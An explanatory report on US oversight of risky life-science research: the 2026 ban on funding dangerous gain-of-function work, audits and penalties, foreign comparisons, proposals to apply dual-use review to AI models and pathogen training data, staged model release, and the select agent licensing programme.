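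NIH acted on the suspension within days of the order, when its *Implementation Update* (2025) asked researchers to look for affected work. On 18 June the agency told everyone it funded to finish reviewing their projects by the end of the month, and NIH (2025) ruled out exceptions for work that met the order's definition. The science office did not approve the replacement policy until 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

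### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The new policy bans federal funding for DGOF research. A project counts as DGOF if it involves a biological agent and seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and if it is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

Wain-Hobson writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven effects appeared in the Fink report. They are even closer to the effects listed in the 2012 policy.

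| Outcome in the 2026 policy | Nearest match in the Fink report |
|---|---|
| Making the agent more harmful | Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous |
| Disrupting useful immunity or a vaccine's effect | Making a vaccine ineffective |
| Making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect | Two separate categories, on drug resistance and on detection |
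| Making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread | Making a pathogen more transmissible, with some overlap with weaponisation |
| Changing which species or tissues the agent infects | Changing which species it infects |
| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent | None |
| Creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | None |

The largest change is the definition of an agent. The 2012 policy covered 15 agents, but the 2026 policy covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment or natural resources. The United States Government describes this as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

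A footnote adds mirror organisms to the first outcome. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, and some scientists fear that immune systems could not fight them. The seventh outcome rules out federal funding for experiments like the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which US government scientists completed in 2005.

The second part of the definition is meant to exclude trivial cases. The policy gives an example that would qualify, a microbe that spreads uncontrollably and fills hospitals until the health system can't work properly. Qualifying consequences can also include lost trade in a farm product, environmental harm, or the spread of dangerous information.

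Agencies may fund research that falls short of the ban, called potential DGOF research, after extra review. This is work that "could potentially" produce one of the seven outcomes and have the same serious consequences. Under the policy, this means experts should expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure for where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk, even though a project that poses a substantial risk cannot be funded.

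Separate rules cover research abroad. Agencies may not fund life-science research in countries that the government lists as of concern, or research by listed institutions and individuals outside the United States. Before funding other risky foreign research, they must check that the institution can provide adequate oversight. The policy mostly exempts purely computational research.

### One proposal under the policy

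Suppose a microbiologist wants to know why some tuberculosis bacteria survive a new drug. She plans to change some of the bacterium's genes, one at a time. Most of the changes will probably weaken the bacterium or do nothing, but one or two might make it resistant. The bacterium was not on the 2012 list of agents, so the DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 would not have required her to do anything.

Now she has to compare her plan with the definitions before she applies for federal money, and attest in writing to her conclusion. Resistance to a useful drug is one of the seven outcomes. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, and doctors could treat a strain resistant to one drug with others, so she might reasonably decide that her experiment could not have serious consequences for society. She would then sign a negative attestation, and her application would proceed as usual. But a cautious colleague could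 argue that a resistant strain might escape and make a drug that doctors need ineffective. If he also thought resistance was likely enough to be a substantial risk, the government could not fund the project.

She decides that the project is potential DGOF research. Before she applies, she and her university's institutional review entity write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. The review entity needs at least five members who know enough about the life sciences to judge the work, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents but doesn't require it, so some may leave them out. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), written in January for the earlier policies, describes a review entity made up of the biosafety committee without its community members.

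The university's designated contact for DGOF research then certifies the application "under penalty of law". If the funding agency is seriously considering the project, the researcher and the review entity must prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it will not become DGOF research, for instance by using a weakened strain. It may also have to cover cybersecurity, laboratory access and how the researcher will share her results. The policy is confusing on this point, because it states that the plan is not for carrying out DGOF "or potential DGOF research", yet only potential DGOF research requires a plan.

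The agency sends the file to a single independent review body for the whole federal government. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, law enforcement and ethics, among other fields. The government must publish their names and confirm they have no conflicts of interest. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the file, but only "to the extent practicable", so the microbiologist can't assume she has approval if it takes longer. Departments can request a 30-day review for emergencies and national security. The policy calls the recommendation final but also says it informs the agency's decision, without explaining what happens if the agency disagrees.

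If a researcher gets a grant, the review entity checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If one of her altered bacteria turns out to be much harder to treat than expected, and the work may now be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, she must stop immediately and tell the university contact, the review entity and the funder within 24 hours.

### Audits and penalties

Most applicants will presumably sign negative attestations, and a careless or dishonest applicant can avoid the extra review by signing one. The policy therefore lets the review body audit "up to 25%" of negative attestations each year, chosen at random.

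If four of the attestations in a given year are false and the body audits a full 25 per cent of all attestations, each false one has a 75 per cent chance of not being audited. The chance that all four are missed is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, so the body would audit at least one of them about two times in three. This would be a fairly strong check on a university that broke the rules repeatedly, but a weaker one on a researcher who broke them once.

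However, 25 per cent is a ceiling, and the policy says only that the body "may" conduct these audits. If it audited 5 per cent, all four would go unaudited about 81 per cent of the time. The NIH alone receives tens of thousands of grant applications a year, so auditing close to a quarter of the attestations would take a large staff. The auditors would also have to recognise false attestations, which is difficult when honest experts disagree about the definition.

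A researcher who breaks the rules can lose her current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The same penalties can apply if she fails "to recognize and report" dangerous gain-of-function research that nobody had anticipated. The government may treat her violation as her university's, which gives the university a strong reason to check her attestation and perhaps to discourage her from applying.

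Every grant and contract must also state that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which people who knowingly make false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus a fine for each claim. A private citizen, such as a laboratory technician, can bring a case on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* lists this among the main legal risks for universities.

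An honest mistake about the definition should not be enough to lose such a case, because the law requires the person to have known that the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly ignored the truth. The Supreme Court also held in 2016 that a requirement is not material just because the government labels it so. But defending a case is expensive even for a university that wins, and university lawyers may advise caution long before anyone sues.

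Universities also have to report their privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF research. The policy encourages them to stop privately funded DGOF work, but its ban applies only to federal funding.

### The suspended projects

The NIH's suspensions under the 2025 order give some idea of how officials apply the seven outcomes without a list. In July 2025 the agency suspended funding for about 40 projects. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It also reported that an NIH official, in a letter to the White House, had flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension.

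Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so experts don't generally expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without working directly with a pathogen, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public.

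These projects were still on hold when the new policy came out a year later. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that they will remain paused until the agency has its own rules for carrying out the policy and the review body exists. The body was due within 90 days and the rules within 120. Those deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November if counted from the policy's approval, or on 26 October and 25 November if counted from its release by the White House eight days later. A different passage in the policy allows 180 days for agencies' guidance. It is unclear whether the government met either deadline. If it missed them, work that the NIH suspended in the summer of 2025 may still be on hold because it cannot yet be reviewed.

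### Arguments over the wording

Critics had complained about vague wording since the May 2025 order. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time that several experts thought the order could stop useful, low-risk studies, while Lipsitch cautiously supported it. The policy kept much of the order's language. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who had applauded parts of the 2024 policy, thought this one was intended to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

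Gronvall also pointed out that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. The mousepox researchers would probably have signed a negative attestation in good faith. The policy allows for this by requiring researchers to keep checking as results come in. But someone who fears a five-year ban may choose a safer subject, leaving the results of the abandoned experiment unknown.

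The American Society for Microbiology accepts that pathogen research needs robust oversight, but ASM (2026) calls the line between dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written". Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in facilities and training to make research safe instead of risking a ban on work that helps to detect and treat disease. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), questioned which gap in the existing system the new review body would fill.

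Supporters have a good answer to Doran, which is that agencies referred very few projects for outside review under the 2017 framework and had a stake in research they wanted to fund. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer be grading their own work. The review body must also report publicly each year on its recommendations, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about secrecy in 2024. The United States Government argues that one standard is clearer than the several policies it replaced, and that the policy is not meant to impede basic research or the development of medical countermeasures.

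Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the extra review of uncertain cases because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. He also thinks that critics confuse dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research with the much larger field of gain-of-function research, most of which is harmless. He argues in his essay *Headwinds and harm* that scientists need to study dangerous natural viruses because those viruses already threaten people, whereas an enhanced virus adds a new danger. He challenges his opponents to name one case in which DGOF research helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine.

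Defenders of the H5N1 experiments usually reply that health officials learned from the results which mutations to look for in wild strains. This benefit is real, but its size is disputed because the same mutation can behave differently in another strain. Wain-Hobson's challenge is hardest to answer for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and is a much weaker reason to suspend research on tuberculosis or antibodies.

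Those suspensions may have resulted from a hurried internal review, which the independent body is supposed to replace, but that body will apply almost the same definition. It would help if the government published examples of projects that do and do not meet the definition, or agreed on how to judge likelihood and harm. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria that both human experts and AI systems could use in reviews. Such criteria would bring back some of the predictability of a list, but probably some of its gaps too.

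The guidance for universities was the obvious place to settle these questions. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, points out that institutions and researchers have the first responsibility for identifying potential DGOF work. They also have to create their review entities by January 2027, within 180 days of the policy's issue. If the guidance is late or vague, each university will have to interpret the definition itself, and the same experiment might need federal review at one university but not another.

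### Canada and the World Health Organization

Canada reviews dual-use research through a licensing law that applies to both private and publicly funded laboratories. A research organisation that wants a licence to work with human pathogens has to give the Public Health Agency of Canada a plan for identifying dual-use research and managing the risks. The law therefore covers companies that the American policy can only encourage to comply, but it leaves more of the judgement about individual experiments to the licence holder. Canada has no general ban on the seven outcomes.

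In September 2022 the World Health Organization, which has no power to license or ban research, published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*. The framework covers biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and dual-use research together. It offers governments, funders, institutions, researchers and publishers shared principles, practical tools and steps for building their own systems, and leaves each country to decide which research needs review and what to prohibit.

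This flexibility makes sense for an organisation whose members range from countries with several BSL-4 laboratories to countries with hardly any biosafety staff. But a government can endorse the framework without acting on it. A researcher whose project is illegal or ineligible for funding in one country might still be able to take it to another.

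## Dual-use review applied to AI research, data and model release

The July 2026 ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research still allows researchers to use federal money to design a dangerous microbe on a computer. The United States Government states that purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Entities of concern are the countries, institutions and people on the government's lists of those whose research abroad it will not fund.

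The policy applies once someone proposes to make the microbe. Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to train a model that predicts how mutations affect a virus. The team can build the model and generate designs with it. If the team then applies for funding to make one of those viruses in a laboratory, it must compare the plan with the DGOF definitions, just as it would if a person had designed the virus.

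By then the team may have published both the model and the designs. The policy takes some account of dangerous information. For example, a plan to reduce a project's risk can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript. But the definitions cover research "with a biological agent", so they probably don't apply to a team that does no laboratory work.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and many people who do this work are trying to develop vaccines and medicines. Making a virus is also still difficult. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. They also describe a randomised study of 153 people, in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly help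 novices complete laboratory tasks. But in another study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The policy therefore exempts the stage of research where AI seems to help most.

The White House science office is to convene a group of officials from different agencies to "monitor" developments where AI and biology meet. That is the group's only task under the policy, which sets no date for a first meeting and gives the group no power to review or stop a project. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an oversight body that will review how people use the technology, which may overstate its role.

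### Seven categories for language models

Some researchers would apply dual-use review to AI itself, even when it has nothing to do with biology. The US biosecurity board had used seven effects to identify dual-use research of concern (DURC). In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) rewrote each one for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

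| Effect in biology | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Making an agent more harmful | More persuasive disinformation, faked images and stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effect | Outpacing defences such as fact-checking and content moderation |
| Resisting treatment or evading detection | Behaviour that people can't predict, detect or reliably control |
| Making an agent more stable or easier to spread | Disguising malicious code, and producing harmful text faster than people can check it |
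| Changing which species an agent infects | Making attacks so cheap that many more people can carry them out |
| Making a population more susceptible | Making people so reliant on AI that its abuse does more damage |
| Creating a new agent or recreating an extinct one | New abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

Some of these analogies work well. A paper on how to fool every detector of AI-written text resembles a paper on how to get around a vaccine. Others are strained, such as the one between the range of species a virus can infect and the cost of sending fraudulent emails.

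A bigger problem is that the biological categories describe what one experiment might do to a microbe, while the new ones mostly describe language models in general. Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore conclude that all powerful generative AI research should count as DURC, although officials created that category to pick out a small part of biological research. In *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, Undheim (2024) considered an even broader hypothesis, that most or all AI development should immediately come under the DURC rules. He had little research to test it against. Of the 204 sources in his review, only five papers, an editorial and a popular article discussed how generative AI would affect synthetic biology.

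Grinbaum and Adomaitis want developers to run standard tests of how easily someone could abuse a model, and independent testers to look for unintended harm, with the results published alongside the model. Developers would also check their training data and add hidden watermarks to a model's output so that people could tell a machine had produced it. A set of rules would divide responsibility among those who build, adapt and use a model.

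The proposal doesn't settle who would be in charge, and it doesn't clearly give anyone the job of telling a developer to stop. It mentions voluntary commitments, an industry body and public regulators, but expresses doubt that companies will regulate themselves well while promoting their own risky products. It also raises concerns about excessive bureaucracy and losing the benefits of open research.

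### One AI paper under review

Suppose a university team is working with a health service to persuade more parents to vaccinate their children. The team finds a cheap way to train a small language model to write letters tailored to each reader.

A reviewer going through the seven categories would find at least three that applied. Someone could use the method to make disinformation more persuasive. Every letter is different, so a spam filter that looks for repeated text might miss them. The low cost would also let more people run a fraud. The reviewer might ask the team to have outsiders test how well the model writes fraudulent letters, and to consider keeping its weights private. This would be useful advice that the team may not have thought of.

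But suppose a second team publishes a way to halve the cost of running a translation program. That would make fraud in foreign languages cheaper and lead more people to rely on the program, so this paper also falls into two of the categories. The categories don't much help the reviewer decide which paper deserves more attention.

Biologists had a second test. The 2012 policy required an experiment to involve one of 15 listed agents, and the 2026 policy requires that it be capable of serious consequences for society. An AI version of this test might be whether a paper would let people cause large-scale harm that they can't cause now. The capability thresholds that AI companies use are closer to this test.

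The reviewer would also need some way to make the team act on the review. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that funding conditions would not apply to most large AI developers, but they think the dual-use label would still have symbolic and political value because it would show that governments take the technology seriously. That may be true, but a label that applies to nearly every language model would soon attract little attention.

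### Controlling pathogen data

A much narrower proposal would control the data used to train biological AI models. In 2025, more than 100 researchers at a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar endorsed controls on data that could help people use AI to develop biological weapons. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) suggest how these controls could work. Their rules would cover only newly created data and would start before AI developers could obtain it.

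They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use and limits on downloads |
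| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species, survive outdoors or evade detection | Only for people who have proved their identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people more transmissible, more virulent or harder to treat | Only for approved uses |
| BDL-4 | How potential pandemic viruses could become worse than their known natural forms | Only after advance screening |

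The BDL names resemble those of the biosafety levels (BSL), but Bloomfield and colleagues say there is no other connection. A laboratory working at BSL-3 does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

For the top two levels, researchers would use the data inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that they send their programs to instead of downloading the data. Staff check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers in England already study health records this way. If someone trained an AI model on the most hazardous data, the system would also stop them from removing the model's weights.

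Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. A local or regional committee would check each classification by a fixed deadline, and the Board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment. Whoever ran the secure system would approve its users and have them sign agreements about how they would use the data.

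The proposal rests on four principles, each of which responds to a problem with earlier oversight:

- The rules should be clear enough that similar cases get the same answer. DURC policies asked scientists whether they "reasonably anticipated" a dangerous result, which different people could interpret differently.
- A neutral body should enforce them, instead of a funder such as the NIH and committees at the institutions it pays.
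- Scientists should get an answer by a guaranteed date and be able to appeal. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained that some of their decisions seem arbitrary.
- The rules should apply to everyone, including companies that take no government money.

The proposal doesn't yet satisfy the first of these. Bloomfield and colleagues define their levels by what a model could be "reasonably anticipated" to learn, the same phrase they criticise in the DURC policies. They recognise that the Board would have to replace this with specific families of viruses, types of data and quantities. They also suggest that if Congress is slow to act, the NIH could write the first rules, as it did for recombinant DNA. This would be quicker, but a funder would be enforcing the rules, and they would not cover private companies. Bloomfield and colleagues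 accept that an NIH-only system would be undesirable.

Some evidence suggests that data controls could work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people and other complex organisms from its training data, and the model did badly on tasks involving human viruses. But Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 harmful human viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Keeping data out of one model therefore achieves little if someone else can put it back. This is a good argument for controlling the data itself, but the proposal would not restrict the large amount that is already public.

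The proposal therefore depends on a guess about what data future models will need. Public databases contain many virus sequences, but measuring what a mutation does takes skilled laboratory work. If models need those measurements to become dangerous, controlling new measurements could help a lot. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and spread. If models can learn enough from sequences to become dangerous, the levels would need revising.

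Data controls could also slow the response to an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, so that scientists could share results immediately. This exemption seems reasonable, but nobody could recall the copies of the data once the outbreak was over. Scientists can also send data abroad in seconds, so the controls would only work for long if every country with major biology laboratories had similar ones.

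### GPT-2 and the staged release of models

AI developers have also tried controlling publication. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI instead released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI released a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, it watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked on ways to detect the model's writing. It also gave four research groups early access under legal agreements. One group, at Cornell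 University, studied how easily the model's disinformation fooled people.

OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but they seemed to know little about the technology, and few had explicit plans. It saw no large-scale misuse, but admitted that it could not easily monitor governments or sophisticated criminals.

This doesn't show that the delay worked, since OpenAI would have found much the same thing if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a similar model before OpenAI released the full version, partly to show how easy it was. A student in Munich also made a copy, but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Informal persuasion can evidently work on some people, but a model becomes public if even one person ignores it.

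A staged release can also fail because of a leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on the company's own computers, and that someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Publication norms and conference review

OpenAI drew three lessons from GPT-2. Developers needed better ways to weigh the benefits and harms of publishing. They needed easier ways to let outsiders study an unreleased model, such as vetting a researcher once for several models. And they needed to talk to one another more, because OpenAI had not known how soon its rivals would publish something similar.

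*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model. An outside tester who depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise its model. If the board controlled access, the company could not revoke it to punish a critical tester.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that had discussed these questions with OpenAI, published its own recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to write about the possible harms of their work, managers to think about those harms early, and conferences to consider them in peer review.

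Conferences matter because AI researchers publish much of their work there instead of in journals. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their research, and appointed reviewers for papers that raised ethical concerns. The organisers reported that these reviewers considered 13 of the more than 9,000 papers submitted, and that the conference rejected four for ethical reasons. The following year it replaced the impact statement with a checklist.

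The review changed a few decisions, but there is little evidence that it prevented harm. Researchers have often put a paper online before reviewers read it. They can leave it there if it is rejected, and a company that never submits its research avoids review altogether. Biology journals are not under much more pressure to review papers strictly. The 2026 US policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for manuscripts describing potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, but does not require it.

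Large AI companies no longer release successively larger versions of one model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They more often keep the weights private and vary who can use which abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. Other developers publish their weights on the day of release.

Developers often release biological AI tools openly, including risky ones. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that identified 1,107 tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. It found no correlation between how easily someone could misuse a tool and how freely its developers had shared it, which suggests that many developers choose openness out of habit, without considering the risk.

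### Who benefits from disclosure

OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. Critics used the same comparison. One of the Brown students pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI took nine.

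Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers should not assume that the comparison with other fields holds. Publishing can help both attackers and defenders, and the balance differs from field to field. A paper most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Attackers gain little if they can't understand the paper or could have worked out its contents themselves. Defenders gain if the paper tells them something new, a defence exists, and people can adopt it with little expense or effort.

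Software does well on these tests because a company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Locks do badly because they can be hard to repair. When a computer security researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Publishing details of a virus helps defenders more if they can quickly develop a treatment, and less if, as with HIV, nobody has managed to make a vaccine. A design for enriching uranium helps people make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

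Many abuses of AI exploit habits that are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update cannot change that. Detection programs might help, but using them would mean screening private calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases. They do not count the other benefits of open science, so this is not a complete argument for secrecy.

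"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns mainly against copying publication norms from computer security, but the warning also applies to copying them from biology. The H5N1 dispute was about details in two papers, whereas AI researchers may publish a paper, a dataset or a model's weights, and each helps different people.

A paper mainly helps readers who already have the skill and computing power to use its ideas. Large technology companies, which have to defend their own services, can often make the same discoveries themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that publishing does no harm because a rival will soon publish anyway. They say a researcher should choose the rule she would want her whole field to follow. For most AI papers that rule should probably be to publish, since openness also lets outsiders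 see what laboratories are doing. Withholding details makes more sense for a few subjects, such as a new way to remove a model's safeguards that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

Biology's caution is easier to justify for pathogen data. Few attackers could run the experiments themselves, so publication might give them data they could not otherwise get. Vaccine researchers need the data too, but they can identify themselves and apply for it. A trusted research environment might now provide the restricted access that the journals wanted for the H5N1 papers, if it decided on applications quickly.

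Published weights help people who could not afford to train the model. They also help defenders by letting independent researchers study the model and look for flaws. But Chan and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer enforce its safeguards. It is still unclear how much an open biological model adds to what an attacker could learn from published sequences and a search engine.

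A staged release is therefore more useful for weights than for papers, because it gives the developer time to learn about a model before releasing weights it can't take back. The delay is only worthwhile if what the developer learns can change the decision. In 2019, OpenAI said that examples of misuse would affect when it released the next version of GPT-2. A stricter developer would decide in advance which test results would lead it to keep the weights private.

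## Licences, inspections and control of access

A company that takes no federal money can ignore most of the American rules described so far, but not the rules on select agents. With a few exceptions, it is a crime to keep Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria or another listed pathogen or toxin without the government's permission.

The rules on transferring dangerous agents grew out of a case in 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to a white supremacist group, bought plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over what he had told the supplier. In 1997 officials brought in rules for transferring 42 listed agents and toxins. Morse (2015) explains in *Pathogen Security* that officials started from an existing export-control list and considered whether anyone had already made a weapon from an agent, how contagious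 it was and whether doctors could treat it. Until the anthrax letters of 2001, a laboratory that already had a listed agent could keep it without telling anyone. The statutes of 2002 extended the rules to possession and use.

### Getting permission

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program together. The CDC regulates agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture regulates those that threaten animals and crops, and they share responsibility for those that threaten both people and animals.

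Suppose a small company with private investors wants to test a vaccine against plague. It must first register and tell the programme which agents it wants, what it will do with them, which rooms it will use and who will have access. It must also appoint a responsible official, who writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, trains the staff and runs a drill at least once a year. Inspectors then visit. The company can't receive any bacteria until it has its certificate, and it needs separate approval for each delivery.

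A certificate usually lasts three years and covers only the work described in it. If the company wants to use another room or change its experiments, it has to request an amendment. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 records 960 approved amendments, more than half of them changes to the description of existing work.

Registration can be slow. A senior official at a high-containment laboratory said that one of her researchers expected to wait a year (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023, *Catching bugs*). One of the seven new registrations that the programme approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

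Everyone who will handle the bacteria also needs clearance from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, applicants fill in a form and supply two sets of fingerprints. The FBI then searches its records for anything that disqualifies them by law, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. In 2024 its checks identified 18 people whom the programme then barred, or about one for every 234 approvals. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully. Four people appealed and none succeeded.

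A search of records will probably miss an authorised specialist with no convictions, like the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case. Since a 2010 presidential order, the programme has therefore applied stricter rules to "Tier 1" agents, the ones most suited to causing mass casualties or economic damage. These include plague bacteria. According to *Trimming tiers*, the company would have to keep assessing whether its staff were suitable, and staff would have to report relevant changes in themselves and their colleagues. The company would also need three security barriers around the bacteria. Guards or police would have to be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers would have to be strong enough to hold an intruder until they did.

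A university biosafety committee would recognise most of this, but its rules apply to the company only if the company takes federal money. In 2024, 17 per cent of registered institutions were commercial and another 5 per cent were private non-profits.

### Inspections and penalties

Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, when 230 institutions held registrations. They make a full inspection before each renewal and at least one shorter check in between, often unannounced. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a study of about 2,250 violations in which unannounced inspections found more of the high-risk ones. Two of the former officials they interviewed said that laboratories tidy up before a visit they know about.

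If inspectors find serious problems that pose no immediate danger, the institution can agree to a corrective plan and a timetable. Without such an agreement, it has 30 days to fix the problems or it risks losing its registration. If the danger is immediate, the programme can suspend the registration. *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* explains that a suspended laboratory must stop work but may keep its agents in secure storage. This is sensible because moving them in a hurry would create a new risk. The programme can also revoke a registration. Other offices can impose fines, which the 2002 law set at up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution, and unregistered possession can bring up to five years in prison.

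The programme can also suspend part of a registration, so it can close one laboratory without closing the rest of the university. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) can threaten a much blunter penalty, which is to cut off a whole institution's genetic engineering grants.

The programme has a conflict of interest, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run it, also have laboratories that must register with it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw and had not assessed the risks of this arrangement. In Britain, a separate health and safety agency oversees such laboratories. GAO also reported that the programme had never formally identified the most dangerous activities, so its inspectors might be spending their time on the wrong ones.

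Inspections also depend on funding from Congress. A lapse in funding limited the Federal Select Agent Program's work for 43 days in autumn 2025, according to the program's summary of that year's inspection reports. The program sent out 164 final reports that year and twice had to tell an institution to act urgently.

### Experiments that need separate permission

Registered laboratories need further approval for a few "restricted experiments". One kind would make a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Another involves the genes for extremely potent toxins, which in practice means botulinum toxin. In 2021 the CDC added experiments that combine the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The first two restrictions come from the NIH Guidelines, where they are conditions of funding, but for select agents they are also law.

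| Period | Requests | Met the definition | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2013 | 618 | 91 | 31 | 60 |
| 2014–2021 | 113 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The Federation of American Scientists reported the figures for the first period. Those for the second come from *Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, in which Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues (2023) reviewed decisions by their own part of the CDC. All 68 refusals were for experiments on drug resistance. Eleven of the 12 later approvals were for work on botulinum toxin, and the other was for studying monkeypox samples that resisted a new drug.

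*Catching bugs* gives the number of prevented experiments as about ten, a figure rounded from the eight refusals between 2014 and 2021. This leaves out most of the programme's refusals. It is also uncertain how many of the 68 refused experiments would have caused any harm. Smith and colleagues say that in the eight later cases the public health risk outweighed what scientists would have learned, but nobody can check this because the experiments never took place.

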